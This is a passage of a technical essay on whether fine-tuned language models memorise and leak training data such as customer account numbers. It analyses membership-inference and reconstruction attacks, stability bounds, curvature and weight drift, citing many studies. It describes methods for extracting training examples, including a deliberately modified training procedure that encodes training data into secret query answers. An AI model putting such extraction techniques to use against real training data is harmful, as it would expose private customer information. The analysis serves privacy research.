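If the company publishes the model's weights, even a tiny change in them can show whether the company trained on the message. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, consider an attacker who knows the training procedure, every training example except one, and two candidates for the missing example. If training involves no randomness, the attacker can train a model with each candidate and see which result matches the published weights. This works however close the two results are, as long as they differ.

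An attacker can sometimes recover a training example without candidates to choose from. The one-weight model that estimates the average of n numbers is very stable, but once its weight has converged to that average, anyone who knows n − 1 of the numbers can multiply the weight by n and subtract the sum of the known numbers to get the remaining one exactly.

Balle and colleagues derived exact attacks of this kind for linear, ridge and logistic regression. For image classifiers, they trained a second network to reconstruct the missing image from a model's weights, and it produced close likenesses of training images. The attack worked much better when the attacker knew the starting weights, but the attacker did not need to know the order of the training data. Attackers often know the starting weights of a fine-tuned model, because many companies start from a public model.

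Few attackers would know 9,999 of the company's 10,000 messages, but in some cases an attacker can recognise a training example without knowing any of them. For example, suppose the averaging model has a billion weights instead of one, and each example is a random list of a billion pluses and minuses, scaled to length 1. The loss is half the squared distance between the weights and the example. After full-batch training on 10,000 examples until the weights settle at the average, the loss is about 0.0001 lower on a training example than on a new one. Chance variation between examples is only about 0.0000003, so an attacker who can see exact losses can recognise practically every training example. Yet replacing one training example never changes the loss on any example by more than 0.0004.

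Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that some convex problems make this kind of leak unavoidable for any procedure that reaches a given accuracy from about as few examples as possible. For each such procedure, there is a data source for which an attacker who knows the source can use the weights to identify a constant fraction of the training examples, while rarely mistaking a new example for one of them. The result requires many more weights than examples, and it applies to both stable and unstable procedures.

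How far this extends depends on the learning problem. *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓₚ Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider family of convex problems. In many of them, such leaks become unavoidable at almost exactly the level of accuracy that differentially private training cannot reach. In classification with a sufficiently simple set of rules, however, a learner can be accurate while exposing at most a small part of a large dataset. Both groups also constructed their data sources to be difficult, so their theorems do not show that customer messages would leak in this way.

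An attacker can use a precise enough membership test to extract a short secret. If they have the rest of the customer's message, they could insert each of the billion possible account numbers and test every version. This works if the test gives fewer than about one false alarm in a billion.

*A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (Levi and Dagan, 2026) proves a general version of this argument. The attacker designs the data source and knows a list of n²/δ candidates that includes the n training examples. If the membership test has a false-alarm rate of around δ²/n², running it on the whole list recovers about as many training examples as the test can detect and, with probability close to 1 − δ, returns no other candidates. With 10,000 training examples and δ = 0.01, the list has ten billion candidates and the false-alarm rate must be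 about one in a trillion.

Stability on average also leaves room for deliberate leakage. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) modified a training procedure so that each training example determines a secret query, to which the model gives a coded answer. Anyone with the key can then identify the training data almost perfectly. The model remains nearly as stable on average as before, because ordinary inputs almost never coincide with a secret query. They trained image classifiers in a similar way with little loss of accuracy. Uniform stability would rule this out, because it covers every possible input, and the answer to a secret query changes completely when the corresponding example is removed.

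*On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (2025) calls the link between stability and membership inference intuitive, on the grounds that a successful attack requires predictions to change noticeably between training examples and new ones. The billion-weight model is a counterexample, since a consistent change of 0.0001 is enough for an attack to succeed.

To limit every attack, a stability bound would have to ensure that the two versions of the training data give overlapping probability distributions over weights. Total-variation stability, one of several notions mentioned in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025), requires this by capping how much changing one example can alter the probability of any event. The cap covers an attacker's verdict, however the attacker computes it from the weights. Two deterministic runs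 whose weights end 0.0001 apart fail this requirement as badly as possible, because each produces its own weights with certainty. Adding noise to the weights can make the distributions overlap, and differential privacy builds on this idea.

### Copies and text the model already knows

A stability constant limits the effect of one example, but an account number may appear in several. If k messages contain the number, the company has to replace all k to remove it from the dataset. Each replacement can change the expected loss by up to γ, so together they can change it by up to kγ. The coupled bound grows in the same way, because all the runs can share their randomness. With ε = 0.006 nats and 100 messages, the cap on the probability of a 20-nat fall in loss rises from 0.03% to 3%. A customer whose email signature includes the account number could easily send 100 such messages, and removing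 exact duplicates would not help if the messages differ in other ways.

Copies also make the memorisation score misleading. If 100 messages contain the number, removing one leaves 99 from which the model can still learn it. The score for each message may be close to zero even though the model can recite the number.

A stability constant also limits only the change in the loss, not its level. Even with a constant of zero, the fine-tuned model could output an account number that the original model had learned from a public web page.

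Morris and colleagues separate memorisation from general knowledge of the language by comparing the trained model with a reference model that represents that knowledge. They count a text as memorised to the extent that the trained model's loss on it is lower than the reference model's. A stability bound does not limit this difference, because it applies only to differences between models trained on neighbouring datasets. If the other 9,999 messages use the same greeting as the customer's, the trained model may predict that greeting much better than the reference model does, even if the customer's own message had no effect.

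### Measured memorisation as a lower bound

Memorisation also puts a lower bound on the stability constant. If including an example lowers the expected loss on it by m nats, the training procedure's stability constant is at least m, because the constant has to cover every dataset, example and text. No proof can give a smaller constant, so if a theorem appears to, the model must violate one of its assumptions.

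Random canaries make this easy to test. If the company draws a nine-digit canary at random, models trained without it cannot have an average loss on it below 20.7 nats, so the company needs to train only models that include canaries. In the experiment by Carlini and colleagues, the loss on a canary that occurred once was 10.1 nats, or 10.6 below that baseline. This was a single run, and the definition of stability averages over the randomness of training. If repeated runs with new canaries gave the same average, the stability constant of their procedure would be at least 10.6 nats. If 20 runs with new canaries gave an average loss 7 nats below the baseline, with a standard deviation of 3, the true average would very likely be more than 5.5 nats below it.

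Ordinary text has no such baseline, so the company would have to train models without the text as well. Do and colleagues note that the original method of estimating memorisation scores required thousands of models.

Measuring the gap between training and test loss takes less compute and also gives evidence about the constant. The expected gap equals average memorisation, and the largest effect of one example is at least the average, so an expected gap of 5 nats per message implies a constant of at least 5 nats. The gap on a single dataset can be larger by chance. For losses between 0 and 1, Feldman and Vondrak proved that the squared gap averages at most 16γ² + 2/n, where γ is the stability constant and n is the number of training examples. With γ = 0.006 and 10,000 examples, this allows a root-mean-square gap of up to 0.028, well above γ.

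A successful membership attack usually gives a much weaker lower bound on the stability constant, because the attacker may be detecting a tiny change. The simplest attack that Yeom and colleagues analysed is an exception. Its probability of guessing that an example was not in the training data is proportional to the example's loss. The attack's advantage, meaning its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, equals the expected gap between test and training loss divided by the maximum loss. If the maximum is 25 nats and the advantage is 0.1, the gap is 2.5 nats, and the stability constant is at least that large.

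Drift between paired runs does not support the same inference, because training can amplify small differences. Suppose the runs with and without the customer's message end with losses on the account number that are 3 nats apart. Replacing an unrelated message might have moved the loss just as far. If every pair differs by 3 nats but the run with the message has the lower loss in only half of them, the average drift is 3 nats and the memorisation is zero. The distance between the two runs' weights is even less informative about memorisation.

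Measured drift in the loss limits what we can prove with this coupling, because its bound can't be smaller than the average drift, but another coupling might give a smaller bound. To attribute a change to memorisation, the company would have to show that including the message lowers the loss on that message by more, on average, than including an unrelated message does.

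## What numbers do the bounds give for a fine-tuning run?

Suppose the company makes three passes through its 10,000 messages, training on one message at a time with a constant step size. The theorems need five numbers:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Messages, n | 10,000 |
| Steps, T | 30,000 |
| Step size, α | 0.00001 |
| Lipschitz constant, L | 10 |
| Smoothness constant, β | 100 |

The run is illustrative. Its step size is realistic, since the fine-tuning runs in *SoFT* (2026) had peak step sizes between 0.000001 and 0.00001. L and β are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. For simplicity, L applies to both the loss minimised in training and the loss on the account number.

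### From 0.006 nats to two billion

If the loss were convex, the bound would be

γ ≤ (2L²/n) Σ αₜ = (200/10,000) × 0.3 = 0.006 nats

That would be small enough to be useful, because the customer's message could then make the account number 20 nats more likely in at most 0.03% of runs, as calculated earlier.

Language models have non-convex losses, however, so the growth recursion has to allow for stretching on shared examples. It gives

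γ ≤ (2L²/(βn)) ((1 + αβ)ᵀ − 1) = 0.0002 × (1.001³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ − 1) ≈ 2.1 billion nats

The whole difference comes from the factor (1 + αβ)ᵀ. When β is very small, (1 + αβ)ᵀ − 1 is close to αβT, so β cancels and the formula becomes the convex one. With β = 100, each shared step can widen the gap by at most 0.1%, but 30,000 such steps can multiply it by about ten trillion.

| β | (1 + αβ)ᵀ | Bound in nats |
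|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 1,300 | 1.1 |
| 35 | 36,000 | 20.7 |
| 50 | 3.3 million | 1,300 |
| 100 | 10.5 trillion | 2.1 billion |

The bound is below one nat only if β is under about 24. At β = 35, it allows the model to learn the whole account number. The length of training matters just as much. With β = 100, the bound is 4.4 nats after one pass, 96,000 after two and 2.1 billion after three.

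### The shared starting point

The cruder limit on how far the weights can travel gives a far smaller number. Each step moves the weights by at most αL = 0.0001, and each run ends within a distance of 3 from the shared pretrained weights. The two runs therefore end at most 2LΣα = 6 apart, and their losses differ by at most 60 nats.

This ceiling is about 35 million times lower than the recursion's result and does not depend on β, but it is still too high to rule out memorisation of the account number. Each run can change the loss by up to 30 nats from its starting value, and a fall of 20.7 nats is enough to raise the probability the model gives the account number from one in a billion to 1.

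Combining the two arguments gives a somewhat better bound. Under the recursion alone, the gap can grow in proportion to its size throughout training. But each gradient has length at most L, so two gradients differ by at most 2L, and one shared step can add at most 2αL = 0.0002 to the gap. Exponential growth therefore stops once the gap reaches 0.2, and after that the gap grows by at most 0.0002 per step. If the program shuffles the messages, the average gap after three passes is at most about 3.8, so the loss can change by at most about 38 nats.

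An example with one weight shows that no proof using only L and β can give a bound below 38 nats. The weight w starts at 0. Every ordinary message has the loss −50w² for |w| ≤ 0.1, and beyond that the loss keeps falling in a straight line, by 10 per unit of |w|. The changed message has the loss −10w in one dataset and 10w in the other. (Adding a constant keeps all the losses positive.) In both runs, w stays at 0, where the ordinary loss has zero gradient, until the changed message moves it to 0.0001 in the first run and −0.0001 in the second. The ordinary messages then push the two weights further apart. After three passes the weights are about 3.8 apart on average, and the expected losses on the changed message differ by 38 nats.

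A language model's loss may look nothing like this ridge, but proving a smaller bound for this run would require knowing more about the loss than these two constants.

### Step sizes that shrink

The non-convex theorem of Hardt and colleagues applies to step sizes of at most c/t. With the same n, T, L and β, it gives a bound of about 0.05 for c = 0.01 and about 1.7 for c = 0.1. The second bound exceeds the range of the loss, which is 0 to 1. The constant step size of the illustrative run meets the condition only if c is at least 0.3, and at c = 0.3 the bound is 2.5.

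The company could express the result for c = 0.01 in nats by capping the loss on the account number at 25 nats when it tests the model. If L and β refer to the loss in nats, the same derivation gives a bound of 0.24 nats. The company could also build a cap into the model it releases. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) does this by mixing the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over all tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a uniform share of 1%, the loss is at most 15.4 nats per token.

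A bound of 0.24 nats would be useful, but it applies to an unusual training schedule. The first step size is 0.01, a thousand times that of the illustrative run, and the last is a thirtieth of it.

The bound is also an average over the position of the changed message in the shuffled data. If the message is first used at step k, it creates a gap of at most 0.2/k, which later steps can multiply by about 30,000/k. The loss can then change by up to 60,000/k². Because the loss runs from 0 to 1, this limit gives no protection if k is below about 245. If k is 2,450, the limit is 0.01.

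The early positions account for half of the 0.05. Each customer's message has a 2.45% chance of landing in one of them, and 245 customers' messages do in every run. If the company keeps a record of the training order, it can tell which customers the theorem does not protect.

### Measured gradients

L has to cover every text and all the weights that the runs might reach, but training programs usually log only the gradients of the batches they happen to use. *SoFT* reports average logged lengths for the first and last tenth of fine-tuning:

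| Model size | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| 7 billion | 1.66 | 0.64 |
| 8 billion | 1.01 | 0.18 |

If L were 1.66, the convex bound for the illustrative run would be 0.0002 nats and the shared-start ceiling would be 1.7 nats. But L depends on extreme values, which can't be seen in averages. The logged lengths also depend on how the program scales the loss, such as whether it sums or averages the token losses.

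The maximum gradient norm can be hundreds of times larger than a typical one. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) examined the logs of 32 training runs for tiny bilingual models. About one update in 2,800 had a gradient norm more than five times the recent median, and the largest was 384.6. If L were that large, the convex bound would be 8.9 nats and the ceiling about 89,000. These models were trained from scratch, so the figure does not carry over to fine-tuning, but it illustrates how much a few large gradients can raise the bounds.

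If the company clips every gradient to a length of at most 1, neither run can move further than 0.3 from the pretrained weights. Suppose L for the account number is at most 10 within that distance. Fine-tuning can then lower the loss on the number by at most 3 nats, enough to raise its probability from one in a billion to about one in 50 million. This guarantee would need no coupling and no assumption about β, but it would require a proof that L is at most 10 throughout that region.

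Actual runs may stay even closer to the pretrained weights. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a maximum distance of 0.174 over ten passes of fine-tuning. With L = 10, that would limit the change in loss to 1.7 nats. But fine-tuning on another dataset could move the weights further unless the training program enforces that limit on distance.

Averaging a score over random noise added to the weights gives a provable value of L for any network. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that if the score lies between 0 and 1 and the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.4/σ. For two clipped runs that end 0.6 apart, the average scores therefore differ by at most 0.24/σ. This bound is below 1, the largest difference possible, only if σ is above 0.24,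 and most weights in a language model are much smaller than that.

### Measured curvature

β has to cover every possible text. It is at least as large as the strongest curvature of the average loss, upwards or downwards, so measurements on a sample of text give a lower limit. Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, estimated this curvature for a released model with 70 billion parameters. The values ranged from about −82,000 to 21,000 on Wikipedia text and from −72,000 to 24,000 on news.

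These are rough estimates, each from one random starting vector and at most ten iterations, and none comes from a fine-tuning run. Granziol calls the large negative values strange, because they mean a trained model could still reduce its loss steeply in some directions. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) also reports very large negative values in a model with 120 billion parameters. Its method averages the curvature over a short distance, so it can miss sharper curvature within that distance.

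With β = 82,000, the recursion gives a bound of about 10^7,800 nats. The bound that combines both arguments rises only from 38 to 50 nats, because the gap now stops growing exponentially almost immediately. Once β is this large, its exact value hardly affects the combined bound, which still scales with L². With the same β, the combined bound would be 1.4 nats for L = 1.66 and about 74,000 nats for L = 385.

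The extreme curvature lies in very few directions, which carry only about one ten-billionth of the total weight in Granziol's estimate. A gap in a random direction would hardly grow, but training doesn't push the weights in random directions. *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (2024) measured the gradient's alignment with the most sharply curved directions during fine-tuning at 27% for RoBERTa, 35% for GPT-2 Large and 8% for BART, all older language models.

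The recursion also ignores the sign of the curvature. Positive curvature pulls two runs together if the step size is small enough, while negative curvature pushes them apart at any step size. In the same experiments, negative curvature faded during the fine-tuning of GPT-2 Large and BART, but more of it remained in RoBERTa.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) examined the first 100 fine-tuning steps of a one-billion-parameter model in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. They found that the loss was convex on average along the path of each step. This suggests that real fine-tuning may be much closer to the convex case than the recursion allows, but it doesn't prove that the convex bound holds, because the gap between two runs may lie in a different direction from the step.

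Granziol's results for Pythia, a 12-billion-parameter model, suggest the opposite. The negative curvature disappeared as the sample grew when the text came from Pythia's training data, but it remained on other text. Fine-tuning usually begins on new text, where negative curvature would be most likely.

β can also change during training. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, found that the curvature of a 7-billion-parameter model fell early in training and then rose throughout the rest of it. They also describe a well-known pattern in which the largest curvature of a network trained by gradient descent with a constant step size α tends to rise until it reaches about 2/α. For the illustrative step size that would be 200,000, and the recursion would allow the gap to triple at every step. Choosing a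 smaller step size may therefore not keep αβ small if training lasts long enough for the curvature to reach this level.

Measurements that take less compute can't give β either. The method of Kalra and colleagues needs only five or six evaluations of the loss, but it measures curvature along the direction of the update, which can be much lower than the maximum. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses squared gradient lengths to estimate the sum of the curvatures over all directions. This sum doesn't give the largest curvature, and positive and negative values can cancel in it.

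### What Adam, momentum and attention change

The calculations so far are for plain gradient steps. With momentum, each gradient also affects many later steps. The common version adds 0.9 times the previous update to each new one, so a gradient eventually moves the weights ten times as far as it would without momentum. This raises the shared-start ceiling for the illustrative run from 60 to 600 nats.

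Adam divides each weight's average gradient by the recent typical size of that weight's gradients, so every weight can move by roughly α per step, however small its gradients are. In a model with a billion weights, one step can then cover a distance of about 0.3 instead of 0.0001, and the ceiling becomes roughly 190,000 nats.

Adam can also turn a tiny difference between gradients into a much larger difference between steps. Suppose that at the first step, one weight's gradient is 0.000001 in one run and −0.000001 in the other. Plain gradient descent would move the weight by 0.00000000001 in opposite directions in the two runs. Adam would move it by about 0.00001, a million times as far. With Adam, a small β therefore doesn't ensure that similar gradients produce similar steps. Kalra and colleagues note that the relevant curvature for Adam is measured after rescaling each weight as Adam does.

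*Semantic Cache Distillation* (2026) notes that standard attention, which lets a language model combine information from different positions in a text, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. The stability theorems need constants for changes in the weights rather than the inputs. For a simplified attention model, *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) derives a smoothness limit that grows with the square of the weights' size and, for large inputs, with the fourth power of the inputs' size, so it doesn't give a single β that covers all possible weights.

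Restricting the weights to a bounded region makes L finite in principle, because there are finitely many texts of a given maximum length and a smooth network has a largest gradient norm for each of them within the region. But the distance that plain gradient descent can travel depends on L, so the size of the region depends on the constant we are trying to find. Clipping the gradients removes this circularity by limiting the distance in advance. We would still have to calculate L over the whole region and for every text.

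### Random labels

Better estimates of L and β might shrink the bounds, but in some cases no valid bound can be small. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this with image classifiers in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained a small version of the Inception network on CIFAR10, a collection of photographs in ten categories, then repeated the training with randomly assigned labels, keeping the network, step sizes and other settings the same.

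| Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

The stability constant doesn't depend on the labels, so the same one applies to both rows. It can't be smaller than the expected gap between training and test error. With random labels the gap is 0.90, so the constant for this training procedure must be at least about 0.90. Any valid bound on it is therefore nearly vacuous for the real labels too, even though the gap there is only 0.14.

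The experiment distinguishes two reasons why a bound can be vacuous: the proof can be loose, or the training procedure can be unstable. In the illustrative run, the bound of two billion nats comes from a loose proof, because the same assumptions also imply a bound of 38 nats. That smaller bound may also be loose for language models, whose losses may be much better behaved than the ridge. With random labels, the training procedure is unstable, and no better proof can reduce the constant below 0.90.

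Only a change to the training procedure can make it more stable. Zhang and colleagues found that, with weight decay, Inception still fitted random labels perfectly but a small version of AlexNet did not. Shorter training might also help. They trained their networks for many passes through the data, so their results don't show that fine-tuning for three passes with small steps is equally unstable.

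Another response is to drop the requirement that the bound hold for every dataset. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) starts from the stability of training on the observed dataset and accounts for how that stability changes on nearby datasets. Such a bound could be small for real labels even if training is unstable on random labels.

This would help the company more with ordinary text than with account numbers. Complaints tend to use similar wording, so a model can predict much of one without having trained on it. Randomly assigned account numbers are like random labels, because a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. If three passes are enough for the model to memorise them, training is unstable on the company's own data, and a bound for that dataset would also have to be large.

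## How far apart do two runs that differ in one example drift in practice?

A few research groups have trained the second run, which is only hypothetical in a proof. They gave two models the same starting weights, order of examples and random draws, changed one thing, and measured how far apart the models ended. This requires exactly repeatable computation, because otherwise even two runs on identical data can drift apart. Graphics processors often add numbers in an order that varies between runs, which changes the rounding.

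To test their theory in 2016, Hardt and colleagues removed a random example from a training set, then copied the remaining data and replaced one example in the copy with the removed one. They trained a network on each version with the same random seed and recorded the distance between the two sets of weights every 100 steps. They did this with three image classifiers and a small language model, which had two layers of 200 units and was trained on 929,000 words.

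The distance between the two runs grew less than linearly with the number of steps. Hardt and colleagues used a constant step size for the CIFAR10 photographs, and with a constant step size the convex bound grows linearly with the number of steps and the non-convex bound grows exponentially. Neither bound predicts that the drift would level off as it did, and they concluded that their bounds were pessimistic.

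In the largest image network, the two runs' weights drifted apart considerably less when the substituted example came at the end of each pass through the data than when it came at the beginning. This agrees with the reasoning behind the non-convex proof, in which a gap that opens early has more time to grow.

They also found that the distance between the two runs' weights often rose along with the gap between training and test error. This is weak evidence of a link, because both tend to rise as training continues. The error gap also doesn't show whether a network memorised the substituted example, and they did not measure the loss on that example separately.

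### What happens after the first difference

Once two coupled runs have used the changed example, their weights differ slightly, and they then train on the same examples until that example comes up again. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied this phase in isolation. They trained a network up to some step, copied it, slightly perturbed the weights of one copy, and continued training both with identical data and randomness. Although they didn't change the data, one of their perturbations follows the gradient of a random batch, so it resembles the weight change that an extra example would cause.

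Besides distance, they measured the loss barrier between the two final models. The barrier is how far the loss rises, along a straight line between the two sets of weights, above the level expected from the losses at the two ends. A barrier near zero suggests that both models lie in the same valley of the loss.

Training from random weights was extremely sensitive at the start. In a small image network, changing a single weight before training created a barrier, even though the change was far smaller than ordinary hardware noise. The same changes had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training. By the halfway point, a change had to be about a tenth of the size of the initial weights to produce a barrier.

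Neither the distance nor the barrier grew exponentially over the course of training. Small gaps can still grow very quickly, as the results for an image network show. Kwok and colleagues pretrained it on one set of photographs, fine-tuned it on another, and perturbed it near the start of fine-tuning:

| Perturbation, relative to the initial weights | Final distance between weights | Loss barrier |
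|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 39.4 | 0.00 |
| 0.1% | 39.5 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 40.4 | 0.00 |

A perturbation a thousand times larger increased the final distance by only 2.5%, so the smallest perturbation must have grown by a factor almost a thousand times greater than the largest. This fits rapid growth followed by levelling off, as in the combined bound of the previous section.

The barriers of zero fit a broader finding that pretrained networks are usually far more stable than randomly initialised ones. Language models were a partial exception. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, on five classification tasks, starting from versions pretrained for 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps. On two of the tasks, the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. They suggest that it may have fitted its pretraining data too closely and become brittle, but they did not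 test this.

OLMo, a model with about a billion parameters, showed a similar pattern when fine-tuned on mathematical word problems for 5,000 steps. The fine-tuning started from versions pretrained on 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, and more pretraining could again make it less stable. Each fine-tuning result averages only two runs, so small differences may be noise. Still, a company can't assume that a base model with more pretraining will make its fine-tuning more stable.

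Training settings also affected stability in the experiments on the small image network. Raising the step size more gradually at the start improved stability, while using Adam reduced it. *The Butterfly Effect* draws opposite conclusions in its main text and appendix about the effects of batch size and weight decay.

### One row in 2.4 million

In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) changed the training data and measured what the model learned from the change. They trained 32 copies of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. Training took 9,536 steps, each on 256 rows of 1,024 tokens. In 24 of the runs, they replaced one of the 2.4 million rows at step 200.

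The replacement rows were identical except for a passage of 194 tokens. This passage was a string of random characters, a biography of a fictional Beatles pianist, or a true biography of Jimmie Nicol, who briefly stood in as the band's drummer. Eight runs used each version, and another eight left the data unchanged. For each of the eight seeds, the four runs had exactly the same weights until step 200.

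To measure learning, Speck and Shepard compared the runs trained on different biographies. They checked how much better a model predicted the pianist's biography after training on it instead of the drummer's, and did the same for the drummer's. The two training sets are neighbours because they differ in a single row, and the comparison cancels the effect of the text around the passage.

Fifty steps after the replacement, the models that had trained on a biography predicted it better by 0.039 nats for the pianist and 0.044 nats for the drummer. The difference had the same sign for all eight seeds. These figures are almost certainly averages per token, although Speck and Shepard do not say so explicitly. The differences rise by about a third when they count only the tokens that carry content, as one would expect of an average, and the other losses they report, such as about 3.2 nats for finished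 models on new text, make sense only per token.

Multiplying by 194 gives the effect on the whole passage:

| Fall in loss on the whole passage | Invented pianist | Real drummer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps after the replacement | 7.5 nats | 8.5 nats |
| End of training | 1.8 nats | −1.8 nats |
| Smallest final effect with an 80% chance of detection | 4.8 nats | 15.4 nats |

A single exposure therefore made the passages about 1,900 and 4,800 times more probable. This is clear counterfactual memorisation, but far too little for extraction. At 3.2 nats per token, a passage of this length has a total loss of about 620 nats, so its probability is still negligible after the loss falls by 8 nats.

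The fall in loss is also spread over many words, at about 0.05 nats per content-bearing token. At that rate, the loss on a three-token account number would fall by only about 0.16 nats. But random digits may behave differently from biographical facts, because the model has nothing else to predict them from.

At the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect either effect. For the pianist, their figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −1.6 to 5.3 nats, so the effect had clearly shrunk from 7.5 nats but may not have disappeared. For the drummer, the interval is about −13 to 9 nats, which includes the original 8.5. The evidence that the effect of a single exposure fades therefore comes from one passage and from a measurement that Speck and Shepard had not planned in advance.

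Fine-tuning may leave much less time for forgetting than the GPT-2 runs, which continued for more than 9,000 steps after the replacement. If the company trains on its 10,000 messages in batches of 32, one pass takes 313 steps, so every message appears at least once in the last 313 steps. About one message in six appears in the last 50. The step size is usually small by then, which should limit what the model learns from those messages but also slows any forgetting.

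### Why weight distance is a poor measure of memorisation

While the effect on the pianist's biography faded, the weights moved further and further from those of the unmodified run:

| Step | Distance between weights | Fall in loss on the passage |
|---|---|---|
| 199 | 0 | 0 |
| 249 | 1.38 | 7.5 nats |
| 299 | 8.72 | not reported |
| 5,049 | 219.7 | not reported |
| 9,535 | 236.9 | 1.8 nats, not distinguishable from zero |

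The distance grew about sixfold between steps 249 and 299 but later levelled off, as in the experiments of Kwok and colleagues. By the midpoint of training, it had reached more than nine tenths of its final value. If it had kept growing at the earlier rate, it would have reached roughly 10^77 by step 5,049.

On average over all 24 modified runs, replacing one row moved the final weights by 44% of the distance between two unmodified runs with different seeds, which had different starting weights and saw the data in a different order. Speck and Shepard regard 44% as a lower limit, because two networks can compute almost the same function with their internal units arranged differently, and this inflates the distance between runs with different seeds.

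Two runs can end up far apart even if the model memorises little or nothing from the example that differs. The row of random characters moved the weights as far as the biographies did, to within 2% at every checkpoint, so the distance carries almost no information about the row's contents. The models' predictions changed far less than their weights. The loss barrier between a modified run and its unmodified counterpart was about 0.15 nats per token, compared with 4.9 nats between runs with different seeds.

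A small distance doesn't rule out memorisation either. At step 249, each modified run was only about 1.4 away from the unmodified one, so the two biography runs were at most about 2.8 apart. Yet their losses on the pianist's biography differed by 7.5 nats, which is at least 2.7 nats per unit of distance. Bounds based on parameter stability multiply a distance by a rate like this one. At the final distance of 237, that would give a difference in loss of up to about 650 nats between a modified run and the unmodified one, more than a hundred times the effect that Speck and Shepard looked for and could not detect.

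The relationship is no more reliable in fine-tuning. Kwok and colleagues compared the final distance with the loss barrier and found almost no correlation for BERT on some tasks, but a clearer one for OLMo. The barrier is an average over many texts, so two models with no barrier between them can still differ on individual examples. Speck and Shepard warn against using weight distance to check whether a model has forgotten a piece of training data, because the distance also reflects changes unrelated to behaviour.

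An example's timing may affect distance and memorisation in opposite ways. Hardt and colleagues found that substituting an example early moved the weights further apart, since the difference had longer to grow. But if the effect of a single exposure fades, the examples a model sees last would leave the strongest traces. The one-weight model described earlier behaves this way, with the largest final gaps in runs that draw the changed number near the end. A customer's message seen early could therefore cause more drift than one seen in the final steps, yet be memorised less.

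Changes in loss can also be misleading if they come from the wrong comparison. At the end of training, one group of modified runs differed in loss from the unmodified runs by 0.052 nats per token on a passage they had never trained on, or about 10 nats over the whole passage. This is larger than either memorisation effect. Speck and Shepard attribute it to drift that the modified runs shared. But the difference had the same sign for all eight seeds, whereas chaotic drift alone should raise the loss about as often as it lowers it. The modified runs had all trained on the same text surrounding the passage, so part of the difference may be something they learned from that text.

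### The missing experiment for fine-tuning

A brief search found no experiment that fine-tunes a language model twice with the same randomness but one example changed. In the closest equivalent, from *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) fixed the starting weights and data order, then repeatedly fine-tuned models with a random 1% or more of the examples removed. They used a small GPT-2 and Gemma-2B, which has about two billion parameters.

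The method aims to predict the results without retraining. It gives each training example a weight, which is 1 if the example counts normally and 0 if it is absent. It then works backwards through the training steps to calculate how the final loss on a chosen text would respond to a tiny change in each weight. Adding up the responses for the missing examples gives the predicted change in loss. For Gemma-2B with 1% of the data missing, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the losses was 0.97.

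Such accurate predictions mean that the examples' effects were nearly additive, so these fine-tuning runs were not chaotic under changes of this size. The method requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, and Ilyas and Engstrom point out that many standard procedures do not. They found that a few hundred steps of earlier training were enough to make a procedure smooth, which agrees with the evidence of a short chaotic phase at the start of training.

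The company could use the same calculation to estimate how each of its 10,000 messages affected the loss on the account number in the model it intends to release. For one test text, this takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model. But the 1% experiments do not show that the estimate would be reliable for a message's effect on the loss on that same message. The test texts were separate from the training data, and errors in the estimates for individual examples can cancel when 1% of the data is removed.

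An estimate based on tiny changes in the message's weight could miss most of the memorisation. If the model has learned the account number almost perfectly, giving the message slightly less weight may barely change the loss, even though removing the message could raise it by 20 nats.

The calculation can fail altogether over long training runs. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that the numbers overflow when the method works back through thousands of pretraining steps. An actual gap between two runs levels off once it is large enough, but the response to an infinitely small change can keep multiplying without limit.

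Two other studies of fine-tuning are related to the missing experiment, but neither carries it out. *A Stability Analysis of Fine-Tuning a Pre-Trained Model* (Fu, So and Collier, 2023) defines stability as the expected distance between the weights with and without one example, and proves a bound on it. The bound assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction around the final weights. The negative curvature measured in the previous section casts doubt on that assumption. The paper's main experiments measure how much test scores vary when the random seed changes. For ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the standard deviation averaged 2.6 points over 11 tasks. A coupling removes this variation, so the figure does not test the bound.

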